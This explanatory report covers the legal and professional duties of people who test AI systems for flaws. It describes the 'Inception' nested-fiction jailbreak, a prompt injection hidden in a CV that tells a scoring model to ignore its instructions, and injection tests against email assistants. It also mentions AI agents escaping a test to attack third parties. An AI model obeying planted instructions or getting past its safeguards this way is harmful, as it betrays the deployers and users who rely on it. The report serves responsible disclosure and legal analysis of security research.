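# Responsibilities of ethical hackers and security firms in finding flaws in AI systems

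## Who looks for flaws in AI systems, and what they look for

Ethical hackers attack computer systems so that their weaknesses can be fixed. Software companies have relied on them for decades, both as hired testers and as strangers who report problems, and AI companies now do the same. The outsiders who test AI systems include security specialists, machine learning academics, firms that test for a fee, and hobbyists with an ordinary chatbot account. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *FLARE-AI*, a paper on how people report such problems, that a developer cannot find every serious flaw alone, especially when customers use a model in settings that nobody considered during development. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, found some way to bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested, as UKTN reported in *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’,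 report finds* (2025).

A "flaw" here means any condition or behaviour of an AI system that lets someone violate a safety, security or use policy, whether or not harm was intended or has occurred. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break a security property, such as the secrecy of data. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred.

### A leak, a prompt injection and a jailbreak

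Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot about a payment and the answer contains another customer's messages. The software around the model may have fetched the wrong record, in which case a programmer can find the faulty line of code and correct it. AI products contain a lot of such software, and it has the same kinds of bugs as other software. The BeyondMachines security advisory *SSRF vulnerability in ChatGPT Custom GPTs actions exposes Azure cloud infrastructure* describes a ChatGPT feature that failed to check the web addresses users gave it and so exposed part of the cloud system behind it. OpenAI patched the bug, which had nothing to do with AI. But the bank's model might instead have reproduced the messages from its training data, and then there would be no faulty line to correct.

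A prompt injection is text planted in material that a model reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of recruiting software that asks a model to score a CV. Without access to the recruiter's computer, a candidate can submit a CV with a hidden line telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview.

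A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its rules forbid. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between people who find flaws and companies, published outlines of two jailbreaks. In one, named "Inception", the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scene and then a second scene inside it where the safeguards do not apply. According to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), it worked with almost identical wording on eight companies' services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. CERT/CC judged both jailbreaks to be of low severity on their own, but warned that an attacker could use them to get instructions on weapons, phishing or malware.

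The example sent to DeepSeek seemed to show its model revealing its hidden instructions and internal settings. DeepSeek answered that the model had made these up, so nothing had leaked, and that it considered the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture. An outsider can hardly check whether the instructions were made up, because only the developer knows the real ones. CERT/CC recorded no statement from six other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

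### How these differ from ordinary software bugs

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, starts from a contrast between conventional programs and AI systems. People write the instructions in a conventional program, and the same input normally gives the same result, while AI systems run on probabilistic rules learned from data. A model may refuse a request several times and then comply with it, so a single screenshot proves little. Under the scheme in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), a report may show that an attack works only some of the time, but it has to state the conditions: the model version, the prompt, the documents and tools the model could draw on, and what it held in memory. The version matters because developers keep retraining and adjusting their models, and a flaw can vanish, or a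 fix can stop working, from one version to the next.

Flaws in AI systems are harder to repair, too. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) trace most AI vulnerabilities to the interaction between training data and training algorithm. Removing one may require expensive retraining, may worsen the model's performance on harmless inputs, and may not be possible at all. They therefore expected developers to leave systems with known vulnerabilities online and try to limit the damage. Their report came out of a July 2022 workshop, before chatbots were a mass product, but David C's later account of prompt injection reaches a similar conclusion. He compares it with SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands separate from typed-in data.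 A language model predicts what comes next from a single run of text, with no internal separation between instructions and data. He thinks nobody may ever be able to fully prevent prompt injection, and advises companies to restrict what a model can do once someone has fooled it.

Not everyone accepts that such repairs are slow. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, contend that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some defences block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The two positions are partly compatible, because a developer may block the "Inception" wording this week and still have a model that can be jailbroken with a different fiction next month. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, suggest recording the unpatchable weakness as a class and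 each working attack as a separate vulnerability within it. Under that scheme only the particular attack can be called "fixed", so a finder who hears that word from a developer should ask whether it means the attack or the whole class.

One flaw can also affect many companies. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* points out that dozens of products may run on the same model and inherit its weaknesses. Models that different companies trained separately may also fail in the same way, as with "Inception". *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, therefore treats jailbreaks that work across a wide range of forbidden requests as coordination problems rather than bugs of a single vendor. Conventional software also has shared components, but an engineer can usually look up which products contain a faulty one, while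 no such list exists of the models that a given prompt will jailbreak.

The last difference is in what counts as a flaw. The CVE catalogue, which numbers publicly known vulnerabilities, limits the term to problems of confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, finds this too narrow for AI. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon does harm through the content of its answer, even though no data has leaked, no file has been altered and the service is still running. It is also hard to say where a broader definition should stop. Musser and colleagues ask, for example, whether someone who wears sunglasses to confuse a face-recognition system has attacked it. No accepted classification settles such cases, and *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) finds the existing lists incomplete or inconsistent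 with one another. The NCSC and AISI also count severity among the open questions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, since the same bypass may matter little in one product and a great deal in another.

Specialists disagree about whether AI flaws are different in kind from other software flaws. Some want separate reporting centres and bounty programmes for AI. Sinha and colleagues disagree, and they give good examples. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general patch, and neither does the insecure protocol that routes traffic across the internet. The industry manages both by blocking known attacks and adding layers of defence. They add that attackers do not care whether the weakest point of a product is the model or the software around it. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) supports this point, since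 a conventional vulnerability can give attackers a way to reach the model. AI flaws therefore seem to differ only in degree when it comes to repair, but the difference is larger for harmful content. The Spectre precedent does not help with a flaw that breaks no security property, and someone who finds such a flaw may discover that no company has a form for reporting it.

### The parties

The people who look for flaws in AI systems come from two trades that have had little contact, conventional security testing and AI red teaming. A red team tests a system by acting as an adversary would. Sinha and colleagues present a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones. All of the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the conventional papers did. But none of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which conventional testers and their clients settle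 the scope and the rules. Testers and clients decide much of what they owe each other at that stage. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, though, and AI testers may well agree on rules without writing about it.

| Party | What it can see | Who pays it | To whom it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-faith researcher, who tests in order to get flaws fixed and takes care to avoid harm | What the public product takes in and puts out; seldom the model's internals or training data | Often nobody; sometimes a bounty | Courts, the developer whose terms of service apply, other researchers |
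| Red-teaming firm | Whatever the contract opens to it, sometimes a model before release | The client, usually the developer | The client |
| Bounty platform, such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd | The reports and messages that pass through it | The companies whose programmes it runs | Those companies, and hackers under its own terms |
| Coordinator, such as CERT/CC | Reports from finders and replies from each company it contacts | Often public money; the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors CERT/CC's notes | Its sponsor, and the parties that trust it to stay neutral |
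| Developer | The model, its training data, its safeguards and its usage records | Customers and investors | Customers, regulators, courts |
| Deployer, which builds another company's model into its own product | Its own software and records; usually not the model's internals | Its customers | Its customers and regulators, and the developer under the licence |

Independent researchers see the least of how an AI system works. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), which calls on developers to promise these researchers protection from lawsuits and account bans, notes that in a closed system they often cannot tell whether a filter, the model itself or the interface stopped a forbidden request. They can report what happened, but the developer has to find the cause. Developers see only their own models, so looking for flaws across companies falls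 to a coordinator. Finders or companies may also call in a coordinator for other reasons, such as a reporter's inexperience or a dispute between the two sides (CERT/CC, *Reasons to Engage a Coordinator*).

Government bodies also test AI systems. AISI works with Anthropic and OpenAI on their safeguards. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes this cooperation as voluntary.

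These are roles, and one organisation can hold several. CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* distinguishes the finder of a vulnerability from the reporter who notifies the vendor, and notes that CERT/CC has at various times been finder, reporter, vendor, deployer and coordinator. An organisation's role in a particular case matters more than what kind of organisation it is. If a red-teaming firm testing one developer's model under contract notices that the same attack works on a competitor's public chatbot, it is an independent researcher in relation to that competitor, with no contract and perhaps no permission.

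### Four kinds of responsibility

People in this field often say that a finder "must" do something without saying where the obligation comes from. It has four possible sources, which differ in whom they bind and in what happens to someone who ignores them.

A legal duty binds everyone, whether or not they agreed to it, and courts enforce it. Under most hacking laws, liability depends on authorization, meaning permission to access a computer. Other laws limit what a tester may keep. Longpre and colleagues warn in *FLARE-AI* that possessing sexual images of children can be a crime even if they are kept only as evidence, and that synthetic images may count. A researcher who gets an image generator to produce such an image, saves it and attaches it to a report may have broken the law twice.

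Contractual duties bind only those who agreed to them. A red-teaming firm signs a contract with its client, and members of some bounty programmes sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements for their programmes on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons cover every finding, and that Anthropic's also covers flaws the company has already fixed. Ordinary users also accept a contract, the terms of service, when they open an account. Those terms generally forbid the outputs that jailbreak testers try to obtain, and the company can close the account or sue.

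A company's vulnerability disclosure policy is its published rules for reporting flaws, and a bug bounty is such a policy with payment. The rules of these programmes set out which flaws are in scope, how to report them and when the finder may publish. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks requires no non-disclosure agreement, allows finders to publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and leaves them free to tell other affected developers. Finders who break a programme's rules may lose the reward or protection it offers. The rules don't bind people who never join, but the law and the terms of service still do.

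Professional norms are what colleagues expect, and people who ignore them get a bad reputation. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) lists among its principles reducing harm, presuming the other side means well, and avoiding surprise.

Most of finders' duties, such as reporting a flaw, waiting for a fix or warning a second company, come from contracts, programme rules and peer norms. The law mainly limits how they test and what they keep. Contracts and norms can conflict. For example, a finder whose jailbreak works on three companies' models may feel bound to warn all three, while the agreement with one of them may forbid it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the wording of current agreements unclear on this point.

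### How software security came to terms with hackers

The norms for disclosing flaws took a long time to form. CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since its founding in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*, but companies went on threatening researchers for decades and took some academics to court. The safe-harbour paper by Longpre and colleagues cites accounts from 2001 and from as late as 2021. Coordinated disclosure developed as a compromise between companies and researchers, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public after an agreed or announced time. Companies published disclosure policies, and some began to pay for reports, including Microsoft, whose first bug bounty Katie Moussouris built. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research. Barton-Cooper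 and Gleave argue that AI companies have since copied a later and more secretive kind of bounty, with a non-disclosure agreement instead of a publication date. Both work for organisations in the field, and Gleave's tests models for developers, so they have a stake in the matter, but Moussouris has made the same complaint about bounties for ordinary software.

### The order of the steps

Anyone planning a test has to know first whether the country's law allows it, and then whether the developer has given permission and what that permission covers. A company that hires a red-teaming firm has to agree with it on scope, access, independence and records before the work begins. If the test harms a third party, someone has to take responsibility for the damage. A bounty programme may accept a finding and pay for it, or reject it, and the platform that connects the researcher with the company has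 obligations to both. Then someone has to tell every other company whose systems share the flaw. Publication normally comes last, though the law may require an earlier report to the authorities.

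## Is the test lawful in the United States?

American law on testing AI systems comes mostly from statutes that legislators wrote for other purposes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the federal law against hacking, and all fifty states have hacking laws of their own. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects the digital locks on copyrighted works. Courts can enforce a company's terms of service as a contract, and anti-fraud laws can reach a tester who uses a false name. A test can be safe under one of these laws and risky under another, which is easiest to see by following four examples through all of them:

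- **The jailbreak.** A researcher with an ordinary account gets a chatbot to write something its rules forbid, in breach of the terms of service.
- **The injection test.** A researcher opens a test account with an AI assistant that reads email, sends that account a message containing a planted instruction, and watches whether the assistant obeys.
- **The leak.** A researcher's prompts make a chatbot show another customer's data.
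- **The open-weight test.** A researcher downloads a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) the developer has published, and attacks it on her own computer.

### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids

The CFAA began in 1984 as a narrow law, and Congress has widened it several times since. The prohibition that matters most to AI testers, section 1030(a)(2)(C), has four elements. A person must access a computer, do so intentionally, lack or exceed authorization, and obtain information as a result. Nearly every chatbot conversation satisfies three of these, because the user reaches the company's servers on purpose and gets text back. Courts also count almost any computer connected to the internet as a "protected computer" under the Act. Whether the conversation was a crime therefore depends almost entirely on authorization.

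An outsider who breaks into a computer accesses it "without authorization". Someone who has permission to use the computer "exceeds authorized access" by using that permission to get or change information without being entitled to do so. Most people who test AI products have an account, so the usual question is whether they exceeded what the account allows. A first offence is normally a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison, but the maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain. Bounty hunters and red-teaming firms work for money, so they would face the higher maximum if a court found that they had no authorization.

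Section 1030(a)(5)(A) separately prohibits knowingly sending a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damaging a protected computer without authorization. Having an account is no defence. "Damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Neighbouring clauses cover people who break in and cause damage recklessly or even without fault. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) considers whether the recklessness clause could apply to companies whose AI agents escape from a test and attack third parties.

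*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), by Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, applies both prohibitions to attacks on machine-learning systems. One is the evasion attack, in which someone alters an input so that the model gives a wrong answer, as when researchers added noise to X-rays until a system classified abnormal ones as normal. The paper finds no damage in such a case, because the attacker has not deleted or corrupted anything and the system remains as usable as before. The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak, which leaves the model unchanged for the next user. It would not apply to a script that sends so many prompts that the service slows down for everyone else, because that impairs the service's availability. In the injection test, the assistant might delete a folder of email, but the folder belongs to the researcher, who has authorized the loss.

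### How Van Buren narrowed it

Until 2021, federal appeals courts disagreed about what it means to exceed authorized access. Siva Kumar and colleagues counted four that held people broke the law if they used their access for an improper purpose, usually by breaching a policy or terms of service. Three others required more, typically that the person had bypassed a technical barrier. A jailbreak from one's own account could therefore have been a federal crime in Texas but lawful in California.

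The Supreme Court took up the disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had accepted money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was entitled to use only for police work. The Court held, six to three, that he had not violated the CFAA. Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files, folders or databases. She described the inquiry as one of gates that are either up or down. Van Buren had access to the database, so his bad motive did not make his search a violation. She pointed out that, on the government's reading, an employee who sent a private email from a work computer could be a criminal.

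In a footnote to the Court's opinion, Barrett declined to decide whether only technology can block access to a system, or whether a contract or policy can too. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* describes the ruling as not fully resolving the split. An AI developer can no longer argue that a user broke the law just by using its chatbot for a forbidden purpose, but it might still argue that its terms put some part of the system off limits altogether.

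Lower courts have mostly been reluctant to treat a breach of terms of service as a violation of the CFAA. In *Sandvig v. Sessions*, researchers wanted to study employment websites using false information and fake accounts, which the sites' terms prohibited, and they sued in advance to find out whether the CFAA made that a crime. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., concluded in 2020 that it did not. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had already held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2019) that collecting millions of public profiles against LinkedIn's wishes probably did not violate the CFAA, because no password protected them. Sacharoff, writing in the *William & Mary Law Review*, called that decision a bombshell because courts had until then only tentatively considered a test based on technical barriers. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in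 2022, after *Van Buren*.

The jailbreak researcher is in a much weaker position once the developer has written to her personally to tell her to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same court held that a company had not violated the CFAA merely by breaching Facebook's terms, but had violated it by continuing to access the site after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses.

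### Whether a prompt can be unauthorized access

These cases were about people who logged in, scraped pages or searched databases, and none involved someone who prompted a computer to misbehave. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) considers how the Act applies to language models. It starts from a paper published that March by Longpre and colleagues, in which 23 experts called for a safe harbour and complained that it was unclear how the Act applies to platforms like ChatGPT. Lawyers can make a respectable argument on either side.

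On the narrow reading, a user who writes a clever prompt has not bypassed any barrier to access, because the company invites users to type whatever they like. The user has not opened a restricted file either, since the model composes the forbidden answer on request, from the same weights it uses to answer everyone else. The analysis of evasion attacks by Siva Kumar and colleagues supports this reading. They found no violation where the attacker only tricks a system into a wrong response without getting around an authentication gate. They reached the same conclusion for courts that took the broad view, but there it depended on their assumption that the terms of service, modeled on Google's, did not forbid such tricks. Chatbot terms today generally forbid them.

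Under the wide reading, a prompt can be a means of unauthorized access even though it is only text. An SQL injection is also only text, yet few lawyers would call it authorized if it extracted a company's customer records. An AI assistant may have access to files, a calendar, a payment system or hidden instructions that the user is not supposed to see. If a prompt gets the assistant to reveal something from one of these, the user has arguably obtained information from an off-limits area, as *Van Buren* describes. The developer can also argue that its safeguards are technological barriers, not merely contract terms.

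The two readings differ on whether a model's refusal is a gate. If, as David C argues, the model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, its refusal is unlikely to be one. But the software around the model often does have boundaries, such as separate customer accounts and permissions for each tool, so it seems reasonable to look for the gate there. On that view, the jailbreak is probably not unauthorized access, because it yields only newly written text, but a prompt that reaches another customer's records may well be. Hidden instructions are harder to classify, because the developer means to keep them from the user but puts them in the same text as the user's own words. No Supreme Court decision settles these questions.

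The injection test carries little legal risk under either reading because the researcher owns the mailbox, the planted message and everything the assistant can reach through that account. Testers therefore have good reason to use their own accounts for both attacker and victim, instead of sending the message to a stranger or a colleague.

The leak is a harder case because the answer depends on intent. If a chatbot unexpectedly prints a stranger's messages, the researcher has not *intentionally* accessed anything she should not. If she then repeats the prompt two hundred times to see how many strangers' messages she can collect, a prosecutor has a much stronger case. Andrew Auernheimer was prosecuted for something similar. In 2010 he and an associate found that an AT&T website would return an iPad owner's email address to anyone who sent it the right device number, and a script that guessed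 numbers gathered about 114,000 addresses. A jury convicted Auernheimer under the CFAA. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014, but only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so it never ruled on whether the access was unauthorized.

Using a leaked password is legally riskier still. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the conviction of a former employee who used another employee's password, a case discussed in the *Harvard Law Review* comment *United States v. Nosal (Nosal II)* (2017). If a chatbot reveals a password, the tester should report it without trying it, even though a successful login would prove that the flaw is serious.

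### Civil suits and the $5,000 threshold

Companies can sue under the CFAA as well as complain to the police. A plaintiff has to show a violation and one of several kinds of harm, usually a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The others include physical injury and a threat to public health or safety. "Loss" covers the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring data or systems. It covers lost revenue only if service was interrupted.

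The loss threshold is low. A company that hires outside consultants to go through its logs for a few days after a leak may meet it with their invoice alone, and the researcher has no control over how many it hires. *Shooting the Messenger* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) examines whether a company can also count the cost of repairing a flaw that a researcher has disclosed to it. If it can, a more serious flaw makes it easier for the company to sue the person who reported it. A sensible objection is that the flaw existed before the researcher arrived, so the company would have had to repair it anyway. *Van Buren* also helps defendants, because the majority read "damage" and "loss" as aimed at technological harm such as corrupted files. Developers who spend heavily on blocking a jailbreak would have trouble showing that kind of harm, and they would still have to prove unauthorized access first.

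### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) where the evidence shows good-faith security research. The department defines this as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith. The researcher must also work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and must use the findings mainly to improve the security or safety of that kind of device, machine or online service, or of its users. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort money from the owner does not qualify.

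The same policy rules out charges for exceeding authorized access where the only limit was a condition in a contract or policy, unless the document bars the person from particular files, accounts or databases in all circumstances. The Department also will not argue that breaching a contract automatically cancels a user's authorization. It does consider authorization ended when the owner expressly revokes it, for example in a letter that the user has received and understood. This second part of the policy may protect the researcher with the jailbreak more than the first, because it applies whether or not her work was about security.

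The definition of research requires the tester to be looking for a security flaw or vulnerability, and much AI testing doesn't fit. Someone who tests whether an image generator sexualises women, or whether a hiring model marks down older applicants, is looking for harm in the output. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that existing protections may not cover such work. The word "safety" in the policy doesn't bring this testing within the definition, because it describes what the researcher does with the findings.

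The policy is also only an instruction from the Department to its own lawyers. A defendant cannot enforce it in court, and a later attorney general can withdraw it. It does not limit a company's right to sue or bind state prosecutors, who enforce state hacking laws with their own wording. In October 2021 Missouri's governor called for the prosecution of a newspaper reporter who had found teachers' Social Security numbers in the source code of a state website and had warned the state before publishing. The county prosecutor declined to bring charges four months later, but the federal policy would not have required him to decline even if it had existed then.

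After the 2024 copyright ruling, the Center reported that the Justice Department was exploring protection under the CFAA for people who disclose AI flaws. Testers can rely on that protection only once the Department adds it to its charging policy. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate in Congress about how to hold AI companies liable when their agents hack others. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) suggests that Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes a human intruder. Acting on either concern would not help someone who tests a chatbot.

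Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviews ten state bills on frontier AI and finds that they regulate developers rather than researchers and contain no safe harbour for security research that uses AI. A Michigan bill, for example, would require large developers to treat a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk. The bill would not forbid a researcher from using a chatbot to sort the results of a security scan. But a developer that has to plan for such attacks has a reason to cut off users whose requests resemble one, and a good-faith researcher's requests can look much the same as a criminal's.

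### Section 1201 and the copyright ruling

Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is a copyrighted work, so breaking the encryption on a program may violate the section even if the person owns the device and copies nothing. The copyright owner can sue, and circumvention is a crime if it is wilful and for commercial advantage or private gain. The section has permanent exceptions, including one for security testing that requires permission from the computer's owner or operator.

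Every three years, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions to the ban on breaking digital locks. One of these covers good-faith security research on computer programs. The researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have its owner's authorization, and must work in a setting designed to avoid harm. The Justice Department based its own definition of good-faith security research on the one in this exemption. The exemption is not a defence under the CFAA or any other law, and it allows researchers to break a lock but not to distribute tools for breaking it.

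In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would allow researchers to circumvent the safeguards of generative AI models in order to study bias. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, a group that campaigns for legal protection of security research, asked the Office to widen the exemption to other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of the research. An app-makers' association, copyright owners and the bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed the petition.

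The Register recommended refusal, and the Librarian followed her advice in a rule that took effect on 28 October 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Register accepted that the research was important but found that section 1201 was not the obstacle. The researchers worked on online platforms controlled by other companies, which restricted them through terms of service and account closures. An exemption from section 1201 would not have lifted those restrictions. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office as saying that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201."

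The petitioners lost because the Office believed that section 1201 did not prohibit the research they wanted exempted. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists three techniques that, in the Office's view, fall outside section 1201 when used on their own: getting past a model's guardrails with jailbreak prompts or prompt injection, opening a new account after a ban, and evading limits on how fast a user can send requests. If a developer threatens a researcher under section 1201, the researcher can cite this reasoning, but it carries less weight than an exemption because a court may disagree with the Office about what the statute covers. The Center adds that breaking encryption or digital rights management for AI research with no security purpose probably remains unlawful.

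The ruling also offers no protection under other laws. For example, the Copyright Office does not consider it circumvention to open a new account after a ban. But under *Power Ventures*, a researcher who has been told to stay out and returns under a new name may be accessing the service without authorization, which is the central offence in the CFAA.

Section 1201 is usually irrelevant to the open-weight test because a developer that publishes its weights has put no lock on them. But to examine a model stored in encrypted form inside a phone or a car, a researcher would have to break the encryption, and she would need the security-research exemption to do so. The exemption would allow her to look for a way to hijack the model but probably not for racial bias in its answers.

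The next round of exemptions is under way. Petitions to renew exemptions or create new ones were due by 24 August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes the one for good-faith security research. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Register intends to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, so the security research exemption should last until October 2030. The Office sorted the contested renewal and the new proposals into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due by 7 December 2026, opponents' by 22 February 2027 and replies by 22 March. A new exemption for AI research outside those classes will have to wait for the round after this one.

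Congress may change who makes these decisions. In June 2026 the House passed H.R. 6028, which would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office, transfer several powers to the Register and have the president appoint the Register with the Senate's consent. In *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* (Mullin, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that the bill would make the office more political and urges the Senate to reject it.

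### Terms of service

According to The Register, the main obstacle for researchers is their contract with the developer. The developer can close an account without going to court or proving anything. If it sues for breach of contract, it would normally have to show what the breach cost it, and a single forbidden answer in a private chat costs it very little. An injunction against further testing is a more realistic aim for the developer than damages.

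Researchers who are safe under the CFAA may still be liable for breach of contract, as *hiQ* shows. hiQ won twice in the appeals court on the hacking claim, but in November 2022 the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake accounts. The company then agreed to a judgment of $500,000. Lawyers for researchers have since found arguments for limiting the scope of website terms, but Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) write in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that it remains to be seen how successful those arguments will be.

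Contract terms matter in the other examples too. The Google terms that Siva Kumar and colleagues used as their model forbid users to reverse engineer a service, disrupt it or build databases from its answers, so an injection test can breach a contract even though the researcher owns both accounts. Open weights usually come with a licence, and some licences restrict how people may use the model. Some companies promise not to enforce their terms against good-faith testers. HackerOne published standard wording for such promises in January 2026. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) notes that the wording applies only to systems the adopting company owns or controls.

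### Tests that use false information

Many tests involve lying, such as signing up under an invented name, telling a chatbot that the tester is a doctor, or showing a doctored identity card to an age check. Xiao and colleagues planned a study of commercial age-verification systems in which participants would wear simple disguises and present various identity cards. The team had designed the study with the CFAA in mind, to avoid any unauthorized access, but their lawyers were more worried about fraud. Xiao and colleagues found that the literature on legal risks for security researchers had largely overlooked fraud, apart from some work on phishing in the 2000s.

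The main federal statute is the wire fraud statute, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. It requires a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements that matter to the victim's decision, an intent to defraud, and the use of electronic communications across state lines. An early textbook on phishing said researchers are safe because they do not intend to benefit from the deception. Xiao and colleagues think the issue is much more complicated. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), decided after their paper appeared, the Supreme Court held that a person who lies to draw someone into a transaction can be guilty of fraud without meaning to cause any financial loss. A tester who pays full price and wants only to study the product can therefore rely less on the fact that the company lost no money.

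The risk still depends largely on what the lie obtains. Telling a chatbot that one is a nurse so that it will discuss overdoses produces some text and hardly deprives the developer of property. Claiming a university post to get $10,000 of free computing credit for researchers comes much closer to the ordinary meaning of fraud. So does giving false details on the form that some developers require before they release a model's weights, although free weights are harder to describe as property that the developer has lost. False identity documents carry the most risk, because a separate federal law covers them and some uses are crimes even if the tester gains nothing. The Justice Department's 2022 policy doesn't help here because it covers only charges under the CFAA.

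### The four tests compared

The table assumes that each researcher works alone, acts in good faith and has no special permission from the developer.

| Law | Jailbreak from one's own account | Injection test on one's own account | Test that exposes another user's data | Open weights on one's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, access | Probably lawful; riskier after a personal order to stop | Low risk while the assistant reaches only the tester's data | Depends on intent; serious risk if the tester goes back for more | Does not apply |
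| CFAA, damage | None, unless automated prompts slow the service | None to others | None from reading; possible if records change | None |
| Justice Department policy | Unlikely to be charged over terms alone; "research" only if the flaw concerns security | Fits the definition well | Fits if the tester stops and limits the harm | Not needed |
| Section 1201 | Outside it, in the Copyright Office's view | Outside it, in the Copyright Office's view | Outside it if prompts alone caused the leak | Applies only if the tester breaks encryption or another lock |
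| Contract | Usually a breach | Often a breach | Often a breach | Depends on the licence |
| Fraud | Low risk, unless lies obtain something of value | Low risk if the sign-up details are true | Low risk, unless the tester poses as the other user | Low risk, unless lies obtained the download |
| State hacking law | Varies by state | Varies by state | The likeliest of the four to interest a prosecutor | Little to apply to |

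A test's legal status can change while it is running. In the injection test, the assistant may obey the planted instruction and then, because of an unsuspected bug, fetch a document from a stranger's account. The researcher now has a data leak to deal with. Her actions in the next few minutes will largely decide how a prosecutor sees her intent, so she should stop, keep only as much of the stranger's data as she needs to show what happened, and write down when and why she stopped.

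## Is the test lawful in Britain, the European Union and elsewhere?

Fewer statutes apply to a British researcher than to an American one, but the main British one is stricter. It makes no exception for research, and a tester can break it without obtaining anything. EU countries have similar offences because a directive requires them, and a few now protect researchers who meet certain conditions.

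### The Computer Misuse Act

Britain passed the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* after a prosecution for hacking failed. *Computer Misuse Act Conundrums* (Raywood, 2019) describes how Robert Schifreen and Steve Gold got into Prestel, a BT online service, in the mid-1980s and opened the Duke of Edinburgh's message box. Britain had no hacking offence at the time, so prosecutors charged the men under the forgery law. The House of Lords upheld their acquittal because that law did not cover what they had done.

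Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function with intent to access a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The attempt doesn't have to succeed. An American prosecutor has to show that the tester obtained information, but in Britain it may be enough to type a prompt in the hope of seeing another customer's records, even if the chatbot refuses. A good motive is no defence, because someone who plans to report a flaw still intends the access.

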